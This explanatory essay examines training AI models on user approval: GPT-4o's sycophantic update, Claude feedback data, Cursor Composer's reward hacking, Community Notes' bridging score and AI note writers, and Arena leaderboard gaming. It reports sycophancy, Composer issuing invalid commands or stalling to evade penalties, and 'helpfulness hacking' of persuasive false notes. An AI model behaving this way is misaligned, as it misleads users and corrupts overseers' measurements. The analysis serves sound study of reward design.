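Han and colleagues saw repetitive goodbyes only in the model with the highest heart weight and judged the model with the middle weight free of visible reward hacking. But more than 60% of the total increase in "bye" had already appeared in the middle model, and its follow-up questions had halved. Counting a suspicious phrase revealed the change at a lower heart weight than reading conversations for obvious failures did.

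### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's case is better known, but the evidence about its cause is weaker. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

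ChatGPT's training already combined many reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Among other things, it also changed the chatbot's memory and how recent its training data was. OpenAI had tested the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial.

The company then tested the combined model offline in areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The company also ran safety tests, but these mostly covered harm caused by malicious users, and flattery can occur without one.

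Users seemed to like the update in a small A/B test, which gave the new model to some people and the old one to others. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved, which is the problem Ziegler and colleagues had warned about.

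The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom thought the model "felt" slightly off. Their main concern was its tone and style, and OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which is based partly on accounts from four employees, the version that won the A/B test, known internally as HH, made users more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off.

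OpenAI had favourable results for the model, but a few people were uneasy about it. The company launched it because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early use and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation), and it says this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

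### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI could report from its own records that it had added the thumbs signal, that its offline tests had missed the problem, that users in the A/B test had responded well, and that some testers had objected. It is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that the changes may each have contributed to sycophancy when combined. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

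OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier post from the same week, was more definite and attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second post, OpenAI attributed it to several changes. It said that the chatbot's memory of users had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that there was no evidence of a broad effect.

Changes that look harmless one at a time can do damage together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below a frank one on the main reward signal, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.4. Any single change leaves it 0.6 points behind, but all three put it 0.2 points ahead. Training would then favour the flattering answer, even though each change had tested well separately. OpenAI's posts include no weights or scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether its case worked this way.

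The rollback also cannot isolate a cause, because it removed all the changes at once and so implicates only the update as a whole. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would need to train the same model without it and compare the two, as Meta did with hearts. Testing every combination of the three changes OpenAI named would take eight models. The success of the revised system prompt does not identify the cause either, because an instruction can suppress a behaviour that came from training.

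User approval had also shaped GPT-4o well before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, who spoke to people involved in training the model. ChatGPT was showing users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained on the ones they preferred, a method it called "local user preference optimization". Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. If this account is right, the April update strengthened an existing pressure to win users' approval, and the rollback left much of it in place.

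Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on users' reactions improved little on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, the comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Approval rose without a matching rise in measured ability. Users were not necessarily fooled, since someone who wants help drafting an email may have good reasons to prefer a model that is no better at science.

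A single case is also little evidence of how often training on user reactions goes wrong. OpenAI explained this update publicly because it failed, and a company has less reason to describe an update that used thumbs data without trouble. Claims about harm to users have a similar problem. According to the Journal report that Low reposted, OpenAI said in October 2025 that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. That number alone is not enough to tell how many would have been ill anyway.

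After the April failure, OpenAI promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider an early trial for volunteers. These changes address the mistaken launch decision, because testers' doubts would now count for more.

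The first post also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when training on feedback. Han and colleagues found that long-term outcomes such as retention can be much harder to predict from a model's responses than hearts are. Long-term satisfaction is also still an approval signal, and a user who never discovers that an answer misled them may remain satisfied with it.

### What users' thumbs reward

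User ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, provide some evidence on that last point. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automatic classifier to examine more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. For example, the chatbot might confirm a user's story of persecution, call their partner "toxic", or write every message they send in a romance.

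All three kinds of conversation received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Among those where the transcript suggested that the harm had actually happened, approval was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's judgements or on messages it had scripted, probably because the evidence of harm often included the user's regret. Approval was still above average when users had adopted a false belief, because users who hold a false belief have no such regret to prompt a low rating.

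The comparison is limited because each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to the whole conversation, and no one knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Users who gave ratings may also differ from those who did not. Still, the ratings in these data gave little warning of the problems. In a broader sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one in a thousand, so the average result of an A/B test could easily hide it.

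Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit the worrying behaviour and used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each, which amounts to up to about 2.5 nats of selection. The rate of worrying responses changed little. This suggests that, at least under mild selection, the reward model neither encouraged the behaviour that users apparently preferred nor corrected it.

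### How companies use the feedback now

Anthropic has since described a way to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without including them in the reward. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought advice about their own lives. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Claude was sycophantic about twice as often when users pushed back, and they pushed back most often in conversations about relationships.

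To reduce this, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations in which users push back. Claude produced two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for its behaviour. To test new models, Anthropic used conversations that users had rated. Claude's website shares a conversation with the company when a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and Anthropic searched these conversations for cases in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It then gave each new model the start of such a conversation, with the earlier replies presented as its own, and checked whether it would continue to be sycophantic.

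Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and the rate fell in other areas too. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the new training contributed, because much else changed between the two models. A version of Claude graded the results. If it misses some of the same sycophancy as the grader used in training, the measured improvement could be larger than the real one, although staff checked a small sample by hand.

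OpenAI has kept user reactions as part of the reward, but it told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted training to stop them from having too much influence and that it balances them with expert review. It also reported less sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, OpenAI's targeted tests found sycophancy in 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies and under 6% of GPT-5's. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers.

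Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Such complaints would be expected if user approval had partly rewarded sycophancy, but the new model may also have lost warmth that was a real benefit to users. Ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations. In December 2025, chief executive Sam Altman nevertheless told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and said it should lead on LM Arena.

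Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now select a friendly style or adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. These settings reduce the need to infer everyone's preferred tone from thumbs ratings, but they don't protect against sycophancy if the friendly style also agrees with users more readily. Complaints about style continue. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* describes efforts to reduce "teaser-style" phrasing in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

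Cursor, which makes a coding tool, relies on user reactions more directly. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours. In A/B tests, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Whether code survives is a more demanding signal than a heart reaction, because the user has to keep working with the code.

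Composer still learned to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to a tool. Discarded examples carried no penalty, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the number of edits was falling, and changed the reward. In both cases the fault lay in how Cursor converted users' behaviour into a score, not in the users' judgement.

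Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder with real users than in simulations, because people trying to finish a task are less forgiving. This is plausible for code that fails to run, but less so for personal advice, since the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs were more likely than average to press thumbs-up.

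## Community Notes as a source of reward

A thumbs-up gives one person's opinion, and that person may share the mistake the chatbot has just confirmed. Community Notes gives a note the most credit when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it, so a writer should gain little by pleasing only one side. Contributors write short notes on X posts, usually with a source, and rate one another's notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". If the ratings meet X's standard, everyone who sees the post also sees the note. Otherwise only contributors can see it, whether raters rejected it or it is still labelled "Needs More Ratings".

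The programme began as Birdwatch on Twitter (now X) in January 2021. At first a note needed 84% helpful ratings, a rule that a coordinated group could exploit. The paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) introduced the scoring method that replaced this rule.

### How the bridging score works

The method counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as

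$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $i_u$ is the rater term (how lenient the rater is), $i_n$ is the note term, and $f_u f_n$ is the rater factor times the note factor. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, and raters who tend to approve of the same notes get similar factors. On X the rater factor closely follows politics, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right. The product $f_u f_n$ raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways.

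The note term measures the popularity a note has left after the model adjusts for lenient raters and for raters who share the note's slant, so it serves as the note's score, often called the bridging score. Recommendation systems use the same kind of model to predict what each user will like, but Wojcik and colleagues used it to give each note a single score for everyone.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the basic rule: X shows a note if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. To find these values, the software minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values:

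$$\sum (r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+\lambda_i\,(i_u^2+i_n^2+\mu^2)+\lambda_f\,(f_u^2+f_n^2)$$

The weights are $\lambda_i=0.15$ and $\lambda_f=0.03$, so the penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on the factors. As a result, when either political agreement or general helpfulness could explain a set of ratings, the model tends to attribute them to political agreement. A note scores highly only when people like it more than their viewpoints would predict.

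The penalty also pulls the note term towards zero, and the pull is strongest for notes with few ratings. Suppose a note's $m$ ratings exceed what the rest of the model predicts by an average of $d$, and the penalty counts for as much as $k$ ratings. With everything else fixed, the best value is

$$i_n=\frac{m}{m+k}\,d$$

The effective size of $k$ depends on how the software scales the errors. If $k$ is 5 and $d$ is 0.5, a note scores 0.25 with 5 ratings, 0.40 with 20 and 0.48 with 100. Bayes' rule gives the same discount for independent noise when $k$ equals the variance of the noise in one rating divided by the variance in quality between notes. The discount stops a note from reaching the top on a few lucky ratings, but a good note that few people rate may never appear.

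### An error that both sides share

Suppose 80% of raters lean left, with a factor of −1, and 20% lean right, with a factor of +1. If the overall mean and the rater terms are zero and the penalties are left out, the note term is the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates, and the note factor is half the gap between them.

| Note | Left approve | Right approve | Plain average | Bridging score | Note factor |
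|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one-sided | 95% | 25% | 0.81 | 0.60 | −0.35 |
| B, accurate and fair | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| C, polished but false | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

These scores are not comparable with X's threshold of 0.4 because the mean is set to zero. The plain average ranks A first because the larger side likes it. The bridging score ranks A last, however many left-leaning raters there are. But it still ranks C above B, because both sides make the same mistake about C and the ratings contain no disagreement that could reveal it.

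Training makes this matter more. Suppose a model starts by writing A and B equally often and C only 1% of the time. The table shows what the optimal policy would write under the KL-penalised objective, for different rewards and values of the penalty $\beta$.

| Reward | $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| Plain average | 0.05 | 88.7% | 9.8% | 1.5% |
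| Bridging score | 0.05 | 10.5% | 77.8% | 11.6% |
| Plain average | 0.02 | 98.4% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Bridging score | 0.02 | 0.2% | 25.0% | 74.9% |

With the weaker optimisation, the bridging score makes the fair note the most common, as its designers hoped. With the stronger optimisation, three-quarters of the notes are false. The plain average never produces many copies of C, but only because A's one-sided appeal scores slightly higher. The bridging score doesn't reward that appeal, so exploiting the shared mistake becomes the easiest way to gain approval.

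A mistake that only some raters make can still raise a note's score if it is equally common on both sides. If 60% of raters on each side own cryptocurrency, and only they approve of a note that is too favourable to it, the note gets a factor of zero and a score of 0.60, the same as in a majority vote. A single factor can correct for only one division among raters, and Truong and colleagues point out that people also differ by race, gender, age and income.

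### How well helpful notes track accuracy

Before AI systems wrote notes, the evidence on accuracy was encouraging. In survey experiments, Wojcik and colleagues found that the notes their method selected made readers less likely to agree with misleading claims, with effects comparable to those of professional fact-checks. *Needs More Ratings* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Vaccines are a favourable case because authoritative sources are easy to find. These findings also predate the training of any model on the ratings.

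Helpful status is also an imperfect measure of a note's usefulness. In *GITSEARCH*, Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) cite research suggesting that the status can reflect fluent style, and add that raters may reject an accurate note because it addresses the wrong claim or leaves out context they expected. In their own comparison, people preferred notes from the researchers' system to human-written notes with helpful status 69% of the time.

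Most notes never get a verdict. In Singh and colleagues' data on US political posts, about 92% of notes were undecided, 3.6% were helpful and 4.2% were unhelpful. A note may be undecided because it has too few ratings, or because it has plenty of approval from only one side. Training that counted every undecided note as a failure would teach a model to avoid posts with small audiences, whatever the quality of its notes. Counting only notes with a verdict would remove this problem, but the model would learn mostly from posts that attract many raters.

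### The proposal to train on community feedback

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), who include members of X's Community Notes team, proposed using these ratings as a reward. They called the method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). People and language models would both write notes, but only people would rate them.

In RLCF, a reward model predicts how different types of rater would judge a draft. The system combines these predictions to estimate the draft's note term, and trains the writer to raise it. If the reward model predicted 80% approval on the left and 60% on the right, the simplified calculation above would give a reward of 0.70. Training needs scores for far more drafts than volunteers could read, so it has to rely on predictions of this kind.

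It also brings back reward-model error, which the bridging score makes somewhat larger because it gives both sides equal weight even when one supplies fewer ratings. With 80 ratings from the left and 20 from the right, the midpoint of the two averages is as noisy as a plain average of 64 ratings. More ratings would reduce this noise, but a reward model that predicted everyone perfectly would still give note C the highest reward.

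Li and colleagues call this danger "helpfulness hacking". A model trained to maximise the score may learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong. They expect the risk to grow as models improve, because a capable model can assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. Raters would then find errors harder to catch, much as evaluators did when the code was unreadable in Wen's programming experiment.

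They also warn that the AI writer could adopt one bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and that a large volume of notes could overwhelm the volunteers. Human writers might lose interest once machines wrote most of the notes, and raters could then leave too.

To prevent blandness, the paper suggests extra reward for notes with a new style or a different approach to the research. This could conflict with accuracy, because the reward model's predictions are least reliable for notes unlike those in its training data. The paper also suggests having one AI system attack a note and another defend it, so that raters can see the note's weaknesses before they decide. If raters used such a debate, it could reduce the errors that raters on both sides share. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments with either idea.

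### AI writers before training on ratings

X admitted its first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Developers can now run their own AI writers. Their notes carry a label showing that AI wrote them, and volunteers rate them in the same way as human-written notes.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one of these writers for three months. It used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. They did not train either model on ratings, but before submission each note had to pass a check by a model that X had trained on ratings. The writer produced 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

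The simplest comparison favoured the human writers, since X showed 18.0% of their notes and 13.1% of the AI notes. But AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Shrinkage lowers the scores of notes with fewer ratings, even if people like them equally well. When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings instead, politically neutral raters rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was about the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

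The researchers then recalculated the bridging scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes still scored slightly higher, by about 0.02 after adjusting for differences between posts, but the share of notes that would have been shown did not differ significantly.

Raters can also tag the reasons for their verdicts, which gives some idea of what they liked. The table shows averages across posts that had both kinds of note.

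| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful gave the two positive tags, and raters who did not find it fully helpful (critics) gave the three critical tags. AI notes did better than human notes on sources and tone, but critics called both kinds incorrect about equally often. Because critics made up a smaller share of the raters of AI notes, a smaller share of all raters called those notes incorrect.

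Li and Bakker did not directly check the notes' accuracy. They did find that the AI notes cited sources with better reputations for factual reporting than the human notes did, which is some evidence of higher quality that does not depend on the people who rated the notes. However, only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes led to sites rated for factual reporting, and a note can misrepresent a reputable source.

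R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found a much larger advantage for AI notes, using 31,464 notes written by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were rated helpful. These figures are weaker evidence about writing quality than Li and Bakker's comparison, because they compare notes on different posts and the AI accounts could choose from posts that users had already flagged.

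### Revising notes with volunteers' suggestions

In February 2026, X began collecting more direct feedback on notes written by AI. When an experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a "collaborative note", which volunteers rate and suggest changes to. Grok can then write a new version. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that Keith Coleman, who leads the product, described this as a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback".

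De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May, on 10,600 posts. On average, the final version had a higher bridging score than the first draft, and notes with more revisions improved more. The best version of each note also scored higher than the first draft, but that comparison is less informative because choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours versions that were lucky with their raters.

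Suggestions that disputed the note's main claim were among those that raised the score most. The gain did not clearly depend on whether a suggestion included a link or could otherwise be checked, although Grok was more likely to adopt checkable suggestions. The analysis covered only 285 revisions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also measured improvement by the volunteers' approval, so it cannot show whether the notes became more accurate.

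Very few collaborative notes reached the public. Only 1.8% of the versions earned helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. A shortage of ratings probably explains much of the difference:

| Type of note | Median number of raters | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | 5 | 1.8% |
| Other AI-written | 12 | 14.1% |
| Human-written | 23 | 9.0% |

Each new version starts without ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. Carrying some information over from earlier ratings would help, as De and colleagues suggest. But three-quarters of the posts had no other notes, and some may have been harder or less interesting for raters.

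The volunteers who took part had rated an average of 936 notes each, compared with 252 for raters of other notes, and their political factors were more polarised. Suggestions from the most partisan contributors brought smaller improvements. A model trained mainly on these discussions would therefore learn from an especially active and divided part of the community.

### A note writer trained on the community's judgements

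X's own team has gone further and trained a model on Community Notes data. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, a system that uses two models to write notes. One is Grok 4.20 with a detailed prompt, and the other is CN Grok, a version of Grok that the team trained further on what people had previously found helpful. CN Grok therefore learned from the community's approval, but Miller and colleagues describe the training only in general terms. It may have used reinforcement learning on the bridging score, as Li and colleagues proposed, or examples of successful notes.

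Several further steps select for approval:

- Before any writing begins, one model predicts which posts are likely to receive a helpful note and drops many of the others.
- Each writing model drafts up to three notes, and a model trained on past tags and verdicts picks the best.
- Another version of Grok, trained to predict helpful status, rejects weak drafts. A separate check compares each draft with the system's 100 most recent helpful notes and 100 recent failures.
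- After submission, a model reads the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

Picking the best of three drafts amounts to at most 0.43 nats of optimisation. The later checks are stricter. In the largest group of posts, the system submitted notes for only 11.7% of those with a draft, which adds at most 2.1 nats, though part of this selection is about which posts to annotate. Neither figure includes CN Grok's training, so the total optimisation strength is unknown.

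For posts with images or video, one check goes beyond predicted approval by having a model compare screenshots of the post with screenshots of the note's sources. If the note's claim is that a picture is old, for example, the source must contain exactly the same picture. This catches a type of error that a rater might miss, but many false claims involve no picture.

X's rules give every developer a reason to optimise for approval. The number of notes an AI writer may submit each day depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its recent notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all its recent notes. One version of the calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings, to avoid penalising writers for choosing obscure posts. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. New writers must also show that their links work and that their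 notes are not abusive or too opinionated, but no rule requires an independent accuracy check.

By its own measures, the Community Writer did well in June 2026. It wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that earned helpful status, while its notes received only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Of the ratings its notes received, 29% went to notes that earned that status, compared with 17% for the best human writers.

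These results show that the system wins approval and uses volunteers' time efficiently, but they do not show that its notes are more accurate. They also do not isolate the effect of CN Grok's training, since the filters and the choice of posts contributed too. A better test may already be possible. The system could submit a note from Grok 4.20 alongside CN Grok's on a random 10% of posts. Having fact-checkers judge these pairs without seeing the ratings could show whether the model trained on approval makes more mistakes.

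A few accounts now write a large share of Community Notes. In November 2025, eight AI accounts wrote about 10% of notes, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes that X showed to the public, Alexios Mantzarlis reported in Indicator. This concentration matters because a single model may repeat the same mistake across thousands of posts, whereas thousands of human writers make many different mistakes.

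Raters may also have fewer alternatives to compare a note with. In June, AI wrote all the proposed notes on 42% of the posts that had a helpful note. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI notes and so didn't write their own. But for some of those posts, it may be that no volunteer had the time or knowledge to write one.

A proposed note can do harm even if it is never published. In October 2025, one wrongly said that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. X did not approve the note, but CJR reports that screenshots of it spread and that Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the claim. A reward based on the bridging score would have been low for this note, but it would not have reflected the harm.

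### Raters who work together

The score can also be wrong if some raters are dishonest. To measure this, Truong and colleagues ran X's published software on simulated ratings, where they knew how helpful each note really was. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed as unevenly as on X.

The method made many mistakes even with honest raters. When 2,000 raters each judged all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3% of the notes it should have shown. With realistic, patchy ratings, it usually missed more than 40%. Honest raters' habits could also lead it to show notes that did not meet the standard. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those shown did not meet it, although a note could fall just short and still be fairly helpful.

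The researchers then added raters who marked down notes because they were helpful. If about 12% of raters always did this, the method showed no helpful notes. A coordinated group that attacked only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to block every helpful note from that side, and it hardly affected notes from the other side. When honest raters were polarised or rated mainly their own side's notes, a much smaller group was enough, only 5% of raters in some conditions.

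To remove bad raters, X's software ignores people unless at least two-thirds of their ratings match the eventual verdicts. In the simulations, this worked well while attackers were rare. Once attackers made up about 12% of raters, they changed the verdicts, so their ratings matched and the filter kept them.

The simulated attackers could recognise helpful notes perfectly, which real ones cannot, so a real attack might need more people. But the most active raters on X supply so many of the ratings that a few accounts could dominate a chosen topic. The simulations tested only attempts to suppress notes. To promote a false note, attackers would need approval from both sides. The software infers a rater's side from past ratings, so some attackers could rate like their opponents until it counted them as being on the other side.

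An attack would have longer-lasting effects if a model trained on the ratings. Blocking one note affects one post, but a model trained on repeated failures of notes about a topic may stop writing them, even after the attackers have left. The Community Writer could react within minutes, because it deletes notes based on early ratings and uses recent failures to reject new drafts.

X has several defences besides the filter. Bridging makes it harder for one side to promote its own notes, and an extra rule holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised. The original pilot required a verified phone number and two-factor authentication, which made fake accounts more expensive. Li and colleagues say that Community Notes systems already try to detect coordinated accounts and limit the influence of any one account. If raters reject at least eight of an AI writer's last ten notes with a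 verdict, X limits that writer to two notes a day. This restricts faulty or malicious writers but does nothing about dishonest raters.

Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of notes shown from one side. In their simulations, a coordinated attack cut this share from about 20% to about 1%. But an attack also makes the software's estimates of which side a note favours less accurate, so X would need a way to classify notes that does not depend on the ratings.

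## Votes, upvotes and citations as targets

Developers have also optimised for the approval of communities that have no bridging score. They have tuned chatbots to win votes on a public leaderboard, trained a model to propose research ideas that scientists would cite, and trained another on votes from the programming site Stack Overflow.

Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, is a leaderboard of language models. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reports scores on a chess-style scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of decisive votes. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the top model scored 1,507 in early September 2026 and the rest of the top ten all scored above 1,492. A 15-point lead means winning about 52% of decisive votes, so a trick that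 wins slightly more votes could bring the tenth model level with the first.

Visitors vote on answers to questions they chose themselves, and these questions are not a representative sample of what people need from a chatbot. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's users are disproportionately developers, and that a published set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek but none about Chaucer.

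### Separating style from substance

In August 2024, many people were puzzled that GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, found that part of the answer was style. They extended the Bradley–Terry formula so that the chance of model A beating model B depends on how the answers look as well as on how strong the models are:

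$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's effect, estimated from the votes. The features were length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The difference in length is divided by the combined length, so a difference of 20 tokens gives a value of 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 when they have 500 and 520.

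Suppose the effect of length were 1.2. A model that always wrote twice as much as its opponents would gain $1.2\times0.33=0.4$ and win 60% of votes against models of equal strength. Under ordinary scoring, it would lead them by about 70 points. Style control, as the site calls this method, would attribute those wins to length and rate the models as equal.

In the real votes, length had the largest effect and formatting had a much smaller one. After adjustment for both, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

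The adjustment can overcorrect, because some answers are long for a good reason, such as showing the steps of a solution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate length from the quality that comes with it. The adjustment also corrects only for the features on its list. In April 2025 the site added emojis and emotional tone to that list, as LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* explains. Neither version adjusts for agreement with the user, which Arena voters also tend to favour.

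Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more corrections from May 2026, when the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two randomly chosen models. The corrections were for voters' preference for the answer on the left of the screen and their preference for models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. The first preference is a rating error, but the second could partly reflect a real benefit, if a consistent style makes a conversation easier to follow.

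All these corrections change how the site interprets votes. A developer who trains a model on the uncorrected votes will still teach it to write the kind of text that attracted votes.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, the leaderboard included a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one Meta had released for download. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the released version to the leaderboard, and changed their rules to prevent similar confusion.

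Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of AI models, reports that when someone asked the customised model the time, it gave a list of options with bold text and emojis and did not answer the question. This matches the preferences found using style control, though one example cannot show how the model usually behaved.

Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected if visitors had voted at random. The company has a commercial interest in showing that crowds judge badly. The figure also depends on which votes Surge examined, because even careful judges often disagree when two answers are about equally good.

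Voters may have sincerely preferred the customised Maverick. Its score was misleading because people could reasonably assume it applied to the model they could download. Testing the released version fixes that problem but does not show whether voters' preferences reflect quality.

### Picking the best of many variants

Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased Meta variants tested privately on the main leaderboard site between January and March 2025, plus 16 on its leaderboard for questions about images. Google had 10 on the main site. A company could test several variants, release the one with the best score and never publish the other results.

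Choosing the highest-scoring of several model variants is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. Suppose a company tests 27 variants whose scores would have a standard deviation of 10 points with unlimited votes, and the limited number of votes adds random error with the same standard deviation. The variant with the highest measured score would then appear to be about 28 points better than average. Half of this lead is luck and disappears once new votes come in. The other 14 points remain because voters prefer that variant.

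A preference that persists in new votes can still be a rating error. If the variants differed mainly in length and friendliness, voters would keep favouring the longest and friendliest one.

Arena responded that luck adds very little to a score. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain a company about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. A rough calculation gives a similar initial gain. With 3,000 votes per variant in evenly matched contests, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would lead the average by about 14. Arena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one, but this is true only if "better" means more popular with Arena's voters.

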